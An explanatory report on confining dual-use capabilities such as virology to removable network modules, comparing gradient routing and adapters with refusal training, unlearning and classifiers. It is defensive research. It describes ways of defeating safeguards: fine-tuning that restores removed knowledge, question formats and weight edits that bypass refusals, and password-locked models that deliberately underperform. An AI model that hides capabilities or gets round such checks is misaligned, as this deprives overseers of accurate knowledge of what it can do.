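# Verifying AI capabilities that are confined to known parts of a neural network

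## What does it mean for a capability to sit in a known module?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes a probability for every possible next word or piece of a word. Ordinary training spreads what the network learns across the whole network, so nobody can point to the part that holds, say, its knowledge of viruses. Over the past few years, several research groups have tried to build networks that keep their knowledge of one subject in a known part. They set that part aside before training starts and steer what the network learns about the subject into it. Afterwards, the developer can switch off or delete that part, which should leave a model that lacks knowledge of the subject but is otherwise unharmed.

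Most of this work concerns dual-use knowledge, which has both beneficial and harmful uses. Knowledge of virology, for example, helps people make vaccines but could also help someone make a pathogen. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes a hypothetical developer who wants one version of a model that can discuss advanced virology, for a vetted biosecurity laboratory, and another version that can't. Training two large models would cost too much. The developer could instead train a single model with a virology module and turn that module on only for the laboratory.

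A module is a set of parameters the developer chooses before training and can later identify, switch off or delete as a unit. The shared weights are all the other parameters, which help process every input (papers also call them the core, the backbone or the retain parameters). The target capability is the ability the developer wants in the module. Confinement is the claim that this capability depends on the module and that the shared weights alone do not supply it.

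### Parameters, loss and gradients

Parameters, or weights, are the adjustable numbers in a network. The evidence on confinement comes from models that are small by commercial standards. Most have 5 billion parameters or fewer, and many have well under one billion.

Training repeats one step a great many times. The network computes probabilities for the next token (a word or word piece) of some training text, and the training program compares them with the token that actually came next. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to that token, averaged over the text. With natural logarithms, a loss of 2.3 corresponds to a probability of about 10 percent for the right token, and a loss of 4.6 to about 1 percent. The program then computes the gradient, which contains one number per parameter: how fast the loss would rise if that parameter went up slightly. Every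 parameter moves a small distance the other way:

new value = old value − learning rate × gradient

This rule doesn't sort text by subject, so a paper on herpes and a soup recipe both change the same weights. Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026) point out in *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* that every parameter may therefore be influenced by several sources. But the gradient has a separate entry for each parameter, so a developer can set some entries to zero for some texts, which leaves those parameters unchanged. Gradient routing, the main method for building modules, is based on this idea.

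Fine-tuning continues training an already trained model on a smaller body of text. Developers use it to make a model follow instructions. An attacker who has the weights can use it to restore a capability the developer removed.

### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) describes a transformer as a stack of blocks, from 12 to 96 or more, whose main parts are a set of attention heads and a feed-forward layer (MLP). Each token enters the stack as a list of numbers (512 in the original 2017 transformer). Every head and feed-forward layer computes something from this list and adds the result back to it. The running total is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel that all the layers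 use to exchange information and that does no processing itself.

Attention heads move information from one token's position to another's. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, "The chicken didn't cross the road because it was too tired", the position of "it" needs information from "chicken". If "tired" were changed to "wide", that position would need information from "road" instead. Each head computes a weight for every earlier token and passes on a weighted sum of the information from those tokens' positions.

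The feed-forward layer works on one position at a time. It consists of neurons, 2,048 per layer in the original design, and its output is, apart from a constant, a plain sum:

output = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₙvₙ

Here aᵢ is how strongly neuron i responds to the current input, and vᵢ is a fixed list of numbers that the neuron contributes in proportion to aᵢ. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) conjectured that each neuron responds to certain patterns in the text and that its vᵢ represents the tokens likely to follow them. If that is roughly right, feed-forward layers are a natural place to look for facts. Most people who build modules put them in these layers.

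Switching off a neuron or a head removes one term from a sum, so the operation is exactly defined. But later layers were trained with that term present and may work badly without it. While a module is on, every later layer, including shared ones, can use whatever the module adds to the residual stream, so the module's boundary divides the weights but does not confine information.

### What can serve as a module

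The simplest choice of module is a group of neurons. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) describe a method called GRAM, which adds a small group of neurons to every feed-forward layer for each dual-use subject and multiplies each group's output by a switch that is 0 or 1. In their 800-million-parameter model, the shared part of each layer has 6,400 neurons and each module adds 640 to each layer, for a total of 49 million parameters per module.

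Ghosal and colleagues apply the same idea to millions of tiny modules. Their billion-parameter model treats each of about 6 million Wikipedia articles as a separate source. Each layer has 500 shared neurons and a pool of 8,000 others, and an article's title determines which 100 of the pool it uses, pseudo-randomly. These modules must overlap, and each pool neuron belongs to about 75,000 articles. Leaving one article's combination inactive doesn't affect the others, but permanently zeroing its 100 neurons would also remove at least one neuron from most other articles' modules.

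A module can include attention heads. To separate Spanish from English in a 64-million-parameter model, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (*Beyond Data Filtering*, 2025) reserved one of 32 heads and 64 of 2,048 neurons for Spanish.

A mixture-of-experts model replaces the single feed-forward layer with several, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. The name is misleading in ordinary models. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, examined six and found that the neurons for a given subject were spread over experts that also serve other subjects. Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), in *FlexOlmo*, made experts into real modules in models of up to 37 billion parameters. Each data owner trains one expert on private text while the public part stays frozen, and anyone can later remove that expert along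 with its entry in the router. *EMO* (2026) gets groups of experts to specialize by subject by making all tokens of a document share one pool of experts, but nobody decides beforehand which group gets which subject, so it meets only part of the definition.

Adapters are small sets of weights that a developer attaches to a trained, frozen model. The usual kind, LoRA, adds the product of two much thinner matrices to an existing weight matrix. Removing the adapter restores the original model exactly.

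The last candidate stretches the definition of a module, since it need not consist of parameters. *Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (2025) trains a model to look up facts in a database as it writes. Each entry has the form (entity, relation) → value. The looked-up values do not count toward the training loss, so training does not push the model to memorise them, and a fact can be deleted by deleting its entry.

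### Knowledge, skill and behaviour

Roland and colleagues informally define a capability as the ability to perform a particular type of task. This includes knowledge, skills and behaviours. An example of knowledge is that the herpes virus HSV-1 expresses a single viral RNA when latent. A skill, such as writing a Lisp program or planning an experiment, takes a procedure as well as facts. A behaviour is what a model tends to do when it could do otherwise, such as declining a question. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) built modules for behaviours in a toy grid world, with one expert for walking to squares marked "diamond" and another for squares marked "ghost".

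Knowledge and skill are hard to separate in practice. According to *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026), whether a language model has acquired a fact depends on the task that calls for it. Consistent with this, Zhou and colleagues found that, for material in the same category, the most important neurons for multiple-choice questions and those for free writing overlapped by only 35 percent on average, compared with 61 to 67 percent for two samples in the same format. A test in one format is therefore not enough, because a model that fails a virology quiz with its module off may still be able to use the same facts in another kind of task.

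Most of the evidence on modules comes from loss on text about a subject, not from quizzes. This loss reflects facts, vocabulary and style together. Roland and colleagues call loss a strong predictor of performance on real tasks but concede that it may not give a complete picture.

### The virology module

Roland and colleagues' 800-million-parameter network is the closest thing to the imagined laboratory model. They trained it on 16 billion tokens of general text plus roughly 40 million tokens for each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp code. Its four switches allow sixteen configurations. "Virology" here means whatever the network learned from a collection of life-science papers. Anthropic describes the results as preliminary and has not applied the method to any of its production models.

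With the module off, the model still predicts text rather than refusing to answer, but it predicts certain words less well. On a sentence about HSV-1 latency, which Roland and colleagues picked as an illustration, the loss rises on words like "latency", "expression" and "viral" and hardly changes on grammatical words. The effect also appears in a much smaller model that they trained on children's stories. Given a story in which a boy wakes before dawn to a whirring noise outside, this model continues with a small glowing alien in the yard when its module for alien encounters is on, and with tiny robots working in the fields when it is off.

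A model with the module switched off should still be expected to know something about the target subject, because general text teaches something about almost any subject. The usual comparison is with a filtered reference model, trained from scratch without the target data (the texts that teach the target capability). In the children's-story experiment, the reference model trained without stories about deadlines still predicted such stories as well as the all-data model had after 65 percent of its training. Roland and colleagues call this fraction the compute ratio. For GRAM with the deadline module off, it was 61 percent. Ghosal and colleagues likewise found that a model retrained without a particular article could still predict some facts that appeared only in that article.

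### Five claims in one

"Virology sits in this module" is really five claims, and each can fail while others hold.

1. Switching the module off removes the capability. A module-off model that still handled virology tasks better than the filtered reference model would refute this.
2. Nothing else is lost. The refutation would be a higher loss, or lower test scores, on general text or on the subjects of the other modules.
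3. The shared weights have not learned it too. Signs of virology in the shared weights that the reference model lacks would count against this, even if the model could not put them to use straight after the deletion.
4. The capability does not return cheaply. This fails if fine-tuning restores virology with clearly less text, or in fewer steps, than the reference model needs to learn it.
5. The module does only what its label says. It would be enough to find that the module supplies some ability unrelated to virology.

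Cloud and colleagues' virology experiment, on a model of 0.7 billion parameters, shows the difference between the first two. Deleting the chosen neurons damaged the whole model, raising the loss by about 1.7 on biology text and about 1.9 on ordinary web text. The biology figure alone would have looked like successful removal. An effect specific to biology became visible only after the model was repaired with a short round of fine-tuning on general text.

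One of the first and third claims can also hold without the other. In *Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models*, Raeesi and Roed (2026) deleted facts from the database that a language model uses to look up facts. With lookup disabled, the model's parameters supplied the deleted answer in 0.11 percent of 12,228 trials, so the shared weights held almost none of the deleted facts. With lookup enabled and a database that Raeesi and Roed had filled with decoys, the model still gave the right answer in up to 13.6 percent of cases, because neighbouring entries led to it.

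The fourth claim needs a specific threshold for "cheaply". Roland and colleagues allow their simulated attacker about half a million tokens of target text, and expect that more text would partly restore the capability even in a filtered model. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that models trained on filtered data withstood up to 300 million tokens of hostile fine-tuning on dual-use biology. No module can be expected to exceed that standard, because any network with spare capacity can learn virology from enough virology text.

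The third and fifth claims have to be measured, because the training setup of the 800-million-parameter run does not guarantee them. According to Anthropic's summary, only the virology module learns from virology text, and the general weights are frozen. The run's settings were looser, for good reasons. The shared weights also received updates on about half of the batches of dual-use text, and on a fifth of the general batches the program switched on one of the four modules at random and updated it along with the shared weights. The virology module was therefore updated on about one general batch in twenty, or something like 800 million tokens of general text, compared with 40 million tokens of virology text sampled at three times the normal rate. Roland and colleagues report one reassuring result on the fifth claim. When they gradually turned the module up from 0 to 1, the virology capability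 returned and the average loss on general text stayed flat, though an average could still hide a small unrelated ability.

How much each claim matters depends on the use. A developer who deletes the module and then publishes the weights depends heavily on the fourth claim, because anyone can fine-tune the remaining weights. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) instead proposes keeping the virology module and checking the user's authorisation when it activates. This approach depends mainly on the third claim, because if the shared weights can answer a virology question by themselves, the module may not activate, and then the check doesn't happen.

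## How does a built-in boundary differ from a trained behaviour?

A model can fail a virology question because its developer has switched off a virology module or because fine-tuning has taught it to decline. The developer's grounds for expecting the model to fail the next question too are different in each case.

Assurance about a module comes partly from the network's arithmetic, because a deleted module adds nothing to any answer, and partly from the training procedure, which determines which text could change which weights. A trained refusal is a learned tendency, and the evidence for it is how the model responded to the inputs people have tried. The module gives firmer assurance than this, but neither its arithmetic nor its training procedure proves that the model can't do virology.

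### Deleting a term from a sum

The output of a feed-forward layer is a sum with one term per neuron. If some of the neurons form a module, the sum splits in two:

output(x) = S(x) + m × M(x)

Here x is the layer's input, S(x) is the sum of aᵢ(x)vᵢ over the shared neurons, M(x) is the same sum over the module's neurons, and m is the switch. When m is 0, the module's term is 0 for every x, including inputs nobody has tested. S(x) does not change, because each neuron's response depends only on x and that neuron's own weights.

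The argument extends to the whole network. The first block receives only the prompt, which shared weights have turned into numbers. With the module off in every layer, the first block's output depends only on the prompt and the shared weights. That output is the second block's input, so the same is true of the second block and every later block. As long as the switches stayed at 0, overwriting the module with random numbers would not change the answer to any prompt. Odd phrasings, foreign languages and role-play sometimes get past a trained refusal, but they can't bring back a deleted module because they can change only x.

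A built-in boundary requires a switch that is set from outside the network. In a mixture-of-experts model, the router computes a weight for each expert from the input, and those weights usually add up to 1. A developer who zeroes an expert but leaves its router entry in place has not fully removed it, because it still reduces the weight given to the other experts. Anyone with a copy of the model's weights that still includes the module can set m back to 1, so a developer who publishes the weights has to delete the module first.

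The derivation places no limit on S(x). Suppose the shared neurons add 3 points to the score of the right answer to a virology question and the module adds 4. Deleting the module removes its 4 points, but the remaining 3 may be enough to give the right answer the highest score. The derivation would hold even for an untrained module with random weights, so it guarantees that the module is gone without showing that the module contained any virology knowledge.

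### Which text could change which weights

The training procedure gives some assurance about the shared weights. In gradient routing, the program multiplies the gradient by a mask before each update:

new value = old value − learning rate × mask × gradient

The mask for the shared weights is 0 whenever a text is labelled "virology", so that text has no direct effect on those weights.

An outside auditor who has the finished weights can check only the split between S and M. The weights don't show which texts updated S during training. To find that out, the auditor needs the training code and the data labels, or has to trust the developer.

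Even a complete record would not show that the shared weights contain no knowledge of virology. If a virology paper is mislabelled as general text, it updates all the weights. The model also learns some virology from correctly labelled general text. Anthropic concedes that some dual-use capabilities may be impossible to separate cleanly because they are too closely tied to a model's general knowledge.

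Virology data can also influence the shared weights indirectly, through the module. The module learned from virology text, and whenever it is on while the network trains on general text, the gradient for the shared weights depends partly on what the module adds to the residual stream.

Roland and colleagues used looser settings for their 800-million-parameter run, which left both the direct and the indirect route open. The update rule therefore does not strictly guarantee that the capability is confined in that model, and the evidence for confinement has to come from measurement.

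### Non-interference

If the arithmetic and the update rule both hold strictly, the output with the module off depends only on the prompt and the shared weights. If the target data also never influenced those weights, directly or indirectly, then the output does not depend on the target data.

In computer security, this property is called non-interference. Under the classic definition, a program that handles both public and secret data has this property if any two runs that start with the same public data also end with the same public data, even when their secret data differs. This means the secret data can't affect the public data.

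Tiwari, Gururangan and colleagues (2023), in *Information Flow Control in Machine Learning through Modular Model Architecture*, carry the definition over to trained models. They divide the training data into domains and give each user a policy a, which lists the domains that user may draw on. Take two training sets D and D′ that agree on every domain in a and differ in any way at all elsewhere. Non-interference requires that, for every query x,

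Model_D(a, x) = Model_D′(a, x)

where the equals sign means that both models give the same probability to every possible output. Even the point at which the model stops writing must not depend on the forbidden data. For a virology module, this would mean that the developer could have swapped the virology papers for cookery books before training and got the same module-off model, number for number. The module-off model would in effect be a filtered reference model.

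Non-interference gives authorised users the full benefit of the protected data and everyone else none. Differential privacy, a better-known guarantee, limits how much the training data can affect the output for every user, so even authorised users don't get the full benefit.

Tiwari and colleagues freeze a public pretrained model, then train one small adapter per domain on that domain's data alone. Training a separate model for every possible set of permissions would also work, but 50 domains could require 2⁵⁰ models.

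Separate adapters keep each domain's parameters apart, but the choice between adapters is harder to isolate because an ordinary router learns from all the training data. A domain could still affect the output for a user barred from it, through which adapters the router picks and how it weights them. To prevent this, Tiwari and colleagues compare the user's text only with summaries of the domains that the user may access, and compute the weights from those domains' adapters only.

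One of their selection methods seems to fall short of their own standard of non-interference. To save time when there are many domains, it groups similar domains into clusters in advance and searches only the best cluster. The method recomputes each cluster's centre from the accessible domains, but it forms the clusters using all domains, including forbidden ones. A change in a forbidden domain could therefore alter the clusters, and with them the permitted experts that the search considers. The effect is probably tiny, but non-interference rules out even small effects.

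In *AdapterSwap*, Fleshman, Khan and colleagues (2024) built a similar system on four language models of about 7 billion parameters. They trained a separate LoRA adapter on pages from each of 21 websites and used a retrieval program to choose the adapter for each query. They then measured each model's perplexity when predicting the second half of a document from the first. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, and a perplexity of 10 means that the model is as uncertain as if it had to pick among ten equally likely tokens. The four models had perplexities between 1.9 and 4.2 with access to the right adapter, and between 15.2 and 68.0 without it.

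To remove a document, Fleshman and colleagues retrain only the adapter that learned from it, which they report is up to 80 times more efficient than fine-tuning again on the entire data set. They say this guarantees that the model has lost access to the document. The guarantee holds for what the adapters learned, but the base models had already trained on huge amounts of text, which may well include some of the same web pages. Removing an adapter doesn't change what the base models learned. The retrieval program also learned from samples of every website, including restricted ones, so the system doesn't meet the strict definition of non-interference either.

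### What separate experts give up

Complete separation prevents data from one domain from improving training on another. Tiwari and colleagues measured the effect on 50 Reddit forums using GPT-2, a small, old model. They compared separate adapters with a single model fine-tuned on all the forums together, which is insecure but can learn from all the data. The jointly trained model cut perplexity by 48 percent relative to the public model. The separate adapters cut it by 38 percent when the user had access to all 50 forums, but by only 11.5 percent when the user had access to one. On code from 79 GitHub repositories, the separate adapters cut perplexity by 44 to 62 percent, depending on the programming language, while joint training cut it by roughly 75 percent.

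When the results are converted into loss, the separate adapters kept about three quarters of the joint model's gain on Reddit text and between 40 and 70 percent of its gain on code. The adapters' small size explains little of the shortfall, because in a comparison on the five largest forums, adapters did at most 0.1 percent worse than experts with every weight retrained.

Combining experts at the time of use recovers some of the loss. Tiwari and colleagues run three experts and blend their predictions, which takes three times the computation, although the delay grows by no more than 1.9 percent if the experts run in parallel. Merging the experts' weights into one takes less computation, but it cut perplexity by only 29 percent. Fleshman and colleagues got worse results from merging. For one of their models, Gemma, perplexity was 3.1 with the best single adapter and 588 with an average of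 the best two. *PermDoRA* (2026), which also studies combining adapters for different domains, finds that the domains stay distinguishable somewhat above chance (a score of about 0.65, where guessing gives 0.5) and concludes that such combinations offer no strong privacy guarantee.

For some data owners, these drawbacks are worth accepting. Shi and colleagues mention organisations whose right to use a data set may expire, and toxic text that is useful for toxicity research but does not belong in a product for the general public.

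Non-interference has a more basic limit for dual-use knowledge because it restricts the influence of particular data, and a model can learn the same capability from other data. In the Reddit experiment, when Tiwari and colleagues barred a user from the forum that a text came from but left enough others open, the best improvement was only 8 percent lower than before. The forbidden data had no influence on the output, as the design guarantees, but the model learned enough from the other forums to remain nearly as good at the forbidden subject.

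### A known location without a boundary

A recent design shows that knowing where a capability was written is not enough for any of these guarantees. In *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks*, El Feghali, Patel and colleagues (2026) trained models of 180 and 650 million parameters. Anyone may download the models, but some of their abilities work only for people with a secret key. The key is a list of neurons and attention heads, about 5 percent of the weights, that must be swapped with each other. Both are ordinary English models without the swap, which enables the larger one to handle Spanish as well.

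The private training changed only that 5 percent, so the developer knows where the Spanish capability is stored. But the public arrangement uses the same 5 percent in other positions, so no term drops out of the sum. El Feghali and colleagues therefore penalise changes to the public model's predictions on public text. In their tests, the smaller model recalled all 400 invented biographies with the key and none without it. But, as with a trained refusal, tests are the only evidence that the public arrangement lacks the private capability.

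### Refusal training and post-hoc unlearning

In refusal training, the developer fine-tunes a model to lower its average loss on example requests paired with the replies it should give, some of which are refusals. Refusal training has no counterpart to the switch m, and how the model responds to a request unlike the examples depends on how the training generalises. Nobody can yet derive that from the weights, so developers try many inputs and count the failures.

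Refusal training also doesn't reward the model for losing the underlying facts. Anthropic says its own refusal training and the classifiers that screen inputs and outputs guard against dangerous outputs but don't change the knowledge stored in the model. *No More, No Less* (2026) draws the same distinction, between shrinking the computation a request can reach and denying access through a learned policy.

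Password-locked models are a clear example of a learned policy. In 2024, Greenblatt and colleagues trained these models to imitate a weaker model unless the prompt contained a secret password. According to El Feghali and colleagues, a few demonstrations were enough to recover the locked capabilities without the password.

Post-hoc unlearning tries to remove the knowledge itself from a trained model, so that the model no longer shows a capability. The simplest method reverses the usual training update on target text, which raises the model's loss on that text. Another, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), pushes the network's internal activity on target text towards a fixed random direction while keeping its activity on other text close to the original. Every method needs some such constraint to protect other abilities, because they share weights with the target. Unlearning changes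 the weights, but nothing in the resulting model is zero by construction, and developers again judge success by lower scores on certain tests.

### What edited models still know

In *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, Proud and Fram (2026), of the AI company Reflection, tested how far such falling scores can be trusted. They wanted an edit that a developer could make after an evaluation flagged a dangerous capability. The edit had to survive attack by someone with access to the weights and leave related skills intact. They used harmless stand-ins for dangerous capabilities, mostly geography, film directors and the programming language Perl, in public models of 67 million to 8 billion parameters. No method they tried met all the requirements.

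The geography experiment used two versions of an 8-billion-parameter model that Proud and Fram had trained to refuse certain questions, and to name a plausible wrong place if someone removed the refusal. Both versions refused all 159 test questions. Proud and Fram then had a much smaller model propose answers, and asked the refusing models a yes-or-no question about each one. When the true answer was among the candidates, the refusing models picked it 90.8 percent of the time, with no further training. The original model, before any refusal training, scored 96.2 percent. The refusing models had therefore kept almost all of the knowledge, and changing the question format was enough to reveal it.

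This was less effective as an attack. Across all 159 questions, including those where the true answer was missing from the list, the refusing models were right 83.7 percent of the time. Taking the small model's most common answer gave 85.2 percent, so an attacker would have gained nothing by consulting the refusing model. Capital cities are easy, however, and the result might differ for knowledge that small models lack. Proud and Fram had also looked at some of the 159 facts while planning the study.

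Unlearning left similar gaps. RMU edits deep in the network sharply reduced two models' accuracy at ranking the true completion of a geography sentence above false ones, to between 47 and 60 percent. When asked yes-or-no questions instead, the models still identified the true answer every time. The edits also weren't selective, since all 24 configurations damaged other abilities more than Proud and Fram had allowed.

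In their experiment on film directors, Proud and Fram removed a trained refusal by editing the weights directly. The models then produced fewer correct names than unprotected models, but still ranked the right director first among four in 94 to 99 percent of cases. The comparison between naming and ranking is less reliable because the two formats used different questions and because Proud and Fram had selected attacks that kept the ranking score high.

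Proud and Fram also tried to harden refusal against this kind of weight edit by training against it. Under that attack, the hardened models still refused 89 to nearly 100 percent of the time, while the refusal rate of models with ordinary refusal training dropped to zero. This resistance did not carry over to fine-tuning, which defeated both kinds of model within eight training steps, the fewest they measured.

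Removing a skill, in this case writing Perl, was hard in a different way. Proud and Fram measured the skill by running the programs that the model wrote. When they edited all 36 layers of the 8-billion-parameter model, the share of attempts solved fell slowly at first, then dropped from 45.5 to 11.4 percent within six training steps. This sudden drop makes it difficult to stop at the right moment. Broad edits also tended to damage the model's ability to write Bash, another programming language, before they had removed enough of its ability to write Perl.

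Edits to a single layer behaved much better. In five runs out of five, Proud and Fram found a stopping point where the model had lost more than half of its Perl ability and its other measured skills were within limits. But all five edited models regained at least half of what they had lost after fine-tuning on eight examples. The gentle edits came undone easily, and the drastic ones did too much harm. (Relearning of this kind is a test for modules as well.)

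Proud and Fram also found a problem with rounding. Training programs usually keep weights in a precise number format, while developers publish and run models in a coarser one. Rounding can erase a change smaller than roughly 0.2 to 0.4 percent of a weight. In some early runs, the unlearning effect was 2.3 to 7.2 times smaller in the published copy than in the model during training. Rounding also erased the gentlest relearning attacks, but stronger ones survived, so it is no defence. A deleted module avoids this problem because both formats represent zero exactly.

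They also asked whether finding the right weights first would help, and tried four methods of doing so.

- The first method split the weights of a 67-million-parameter model into components and looked for components that could be deleted to remove single facts. It failed even on the 34 facts used to tune it: weak edits left the facts in place and strong ones damaged neighbouring facts or general text.
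- A related method, on a 1.7-billion-parameter model, lowered accuracy on film directors from 90 percent to between 66 and 70 percent before it harmed neighbouring facts. Untargeted RMU removed about 70 points, although Proud and Fram did not check its side effects at that depth.
- Editing selected internal features of a 2-billion-parameter model gave edits that resisted relearning better than RMU did. But so did several edits to randomly chosen features.
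- Resetting the input vectors of certain names cut recall of facts about them from whatever it had been to 6 percent. Vectors transplanted from a sister model brought it back to around 80 percent. Those vectors carry facts of their own, so the experiment can't settle how much the deeper layers had kept.

None of the four methods clearly beat untargeted editing. Proud and Fram attribute this partly to ordinary training, which scatters related concepts across shared weights, and they suggest training-time modules as one next step.

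Their results are evidence against trained suppression but support modules only indirectly, because they tested no modules. A model with its module deleted should be tested with the same yes-or-no questions that exposed the geography refusals. Those questions can't recover what was deleted with the module, but they could still reveal anything the shared weights have learned.

### Safeguards around an unchanged model

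Developers nevertheless rely mainly on behavioural safeguards to control access to their strongest models. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two products that share one underlying model. Fable 5.2 has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to all users. Organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos 5.2. According to the commentator Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the only difference is that Mythos has more permissive safeguards. Anthropic therefore provides the two-tier access that the hypothetical virology laboratory needed without using a module.

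Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2* describes safeguards that send flagged queries to a less capable model, in most applications Opus 5 for biology and Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity. Ordinary software does the rerouting, and Opus answers without access to Fable's knowledge, but the decision to flag a query is learned. If a classifier misses a dangerous query, the full model answers it unless the model itself refuses. If the model's virology module has been removed, the protection does not depend on recognising the query as dangerous, although the shared weights may still contain some relevant knowledge.

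A great advantage of classifiers is that developers can change them after release. When Anthropic launched the first version of Fable in June 2026, it tuned the safeguards conservatively. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that under 5 percent of sessions triggered them on average, but The Next Web's *Access versus catastrophe* (2026) reports that they blocked almost all biology queries, and users complained. Over several weeks, Anthropic rewrote the rules for what to flag, with advice from experts, and retrained the classifiers. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), published that August, reports that about 85 percent fewer biology queries were sent to the weaker model. Questions about symptoms and lab results now mostly get through, but The Next Web reports that questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still do not.

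A module's boundary would be much harder to change. If a virology module contained too much everyday medicine, the developer would have to relabel the data and at least partly retrain the model. For a large model, that could cost far more than retraining a small classifier.

Behavioural safeguards also work for capabilities that nobody labelled in advance. If an evaluation finds that a finished model is unexpectedly good at something dangerous, there is no module to delete, but the developer can still write new rules for a classifier or train the model to refuse. A classifier can also assess the specific request as well as its subject. Making a live vaccine, as The Next Web points out, means growing the pathogen that the vaccine is meant to stop. A module supplies or withholds that knowledge whether the user wants to make a vaccine or cause harm. A classifier might be able to distinguish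 the two, though Anthropic warns that people with bad intentions disguise dangerous requests as ordinary research.

The two approaches can work together. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* sorts current practice into measures that act on the model, such as filtering its training data, measures that act on its deployment, such as monitoring and access control, and evaluations that inform release decisions. A removable module belongs partly to each of the first two groups, because it changes what the model contains and lets the developer decide who gets which version. A company that runs its own model could switch the module off for most users and still screen their requests with a classifier, in case the shared weights contain some knowledge of virology. Once the weights are public, whoever runs the model can leave the classifier out, leaving only whatever protection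 the weights themselves provide.

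## How can training confine a capability to a module?

Every training step has a forward pass, in which the network computes its predictions, and a backward pass, in which the training program computes the gradient of the loss by working back through the layers. A developer can intervene in either. If the developer leaves a module out of the forward pass, it has no effect on the prediction and learns nothing from the text. If the developer masks the gradient for part of the network in the backward pass, that part still contributes to the prediction but doesn't learn from the text. The methods differ in how they use these two interventions and in how strictly they keep target text away from the shared weights.

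### Separate experts and adapters

Gururangan and colleagues introduced an early method, DEMix layers, in 2021. A DEMix layer replaces the feed-forward layer with several experts of equal size, one per domain of text. Each training text passes through only its own domain's expert, so it doesn't update the others. Text from every domain updates the attention heads. To remove a domain, the developer disables its expert and uses another to process text from that domain.

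The experts share no weights, so each has to learn ordinary English from its own domain, and a small domain may not contain enough text for that. Roland and colleagues tested DEMix on their dataset of children's stories, with four small target topics. They measured its compute ratio, which is the fraction of its training an ordinary model needs to reach the same loss. DEMix scored 0.18 on the target topics and 0.25 on the other stories, while GRAM scored about 0.95 on both.

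The other forerunner is adapter training, in which the developer trains a base model on general text only, freezes it, and then trains one adapter per subject. Both the base and an adapter run in the forward pass, but training updates only the adapter. If the labels were right, deleting the adapter leaves a base model that no target text has influenced.

Roland and colleagues built such a system to compare with GRAM, giving each adapter as many parameters as a GRAM module. They mixed general text into the adapters' training, a common way to avoid damaging the model's other abilities. But the base and the adapters had to share a fixed training budget. On the children's stories, shifting the balance towards general text raised the compute ratio on general stories from 0.82 to 0.90 and lowered it on the target topics from 1.06 to 0.90. The separately trained adapters also interfered with each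 other. In the 800-million-parameter model, switching on all four at once worsened performance in every category, which did not happen with GRAM's modules.

The training procedure seems to matter more than the kind of module. In 100-million-parameter models, Roland and colleagues also tried GRAM with adapters as the modules, and the frozen-base procedure with small groups of neurons. Each procedure gave similar results with either kind of module.

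### Gradient routing

A DEMix expert can't use anything that another expert has learned, because the two never process the same text together. Gradient routing, which Cloud and colleagues introduced in 2024, removes this restriction by using the whole network for every prediction. The developer chooses only which parts of the network learn from each training example.

The method changes the chain rule, which the training program uses to compute the gradient. Let h be any number that the network computes along the way, and let k stand for each of the later numbers that depend directly on h. The program works backwards from the loss using

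G(h) = sum over all k of α(h→k) × G(k) × ∂k/∂h

Here ∂k/∂h is how fast k rises when h rises, and G(h) is the learning signal at h. The developer chooses the weight α for each connection and each piece of text. When every α is 1, G(h) is the ordinary gradient, which is how fast the loss rises when h rises. An α of 0 blocks the signal along a connection, a value between 0 and 1 weakens it, and a negative value reverses it. The choice of α doesn't change how the network computes its predictions.

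Storing a separate α for every connection and every text would take far too much memory. Cloud and colleagues instead use a few masks, typically one for each category of text or token, and apply them in a few layers, which adds negligible arithmetic.

Their procedure for removing a capability is called Expand, Route, Ablate. They first tried it on a 28-million-parameter model trained on children's stories. The target data was the 20 percent of stories that mentioned a tree, forest or woodland.

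1. Expand: they added 64 neurons with random weights to each of the first five feed-forward layers. These neurons were the module.
2. Route: they trained the whole model from scratch. On target stories, they weakened or reversed the learning signal for the original neurons in those five layers, while the new neurons always received the full signal.
3. Ablate: they deleted the new neurons and repaired the damage by fine-tuning on 64 general stories, usually for no more than two steps.

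The mask in the second step depended on the word. "Tree" appears only in target stories, so its α for the original neurons was −0.75, which pushed those neurons to predict it less well. "The" is common in all the stories, so its α was about 1. "Bird" was about four times as frequent in target stories as in the others, which gives an α of roughly 0.27.

For the 0.7-billion-parameter virology model, Cloud and colleagues used a cruder rule. They picked 20 tokens, including "virus", "herpes" and "vaccine" but also "cell" and "DNA". In each of the first eight layers, they let only 80 neurons learn from these tokens. The rule ignored context, so "DNA" in a crime story counted as virology.

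Controlling which text updates which neurons does not guarantee that the neurons will specialise. Cloud and colleagues found this with a small network that compresses pictures of handwritten digits into 32 numbers and then redraws them. They routed the digits 0 to 4 to the first 16 numbers and the digits 5 to 9 to the last 16. They trained a separate test network to redraw all the digits from the last 16 numbers alone. In one version of the experiment, it redrew the low digits almost as well as the high ones, with average errors of 0.09 and 0.08. The features the network had learned from the high digits were good enough to redraw the low ones too, and general medicine and virology overlap in a similar way. The error on the low digits rose to 0.33 only after Cloud and colleagues added a penalty that pushes unneeded numbers towards zero.

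In the tree experiment, the model's performance on general stories fell in proportion to how much text Cloud and colleagues routed. The results also depended heavily on which data they routed, which neurons they routed it to, and what mask weights they used. Routing to attention heads worked even less well, because deleting the heads afterwards badly damaged general performance.

### Selective gradient masking

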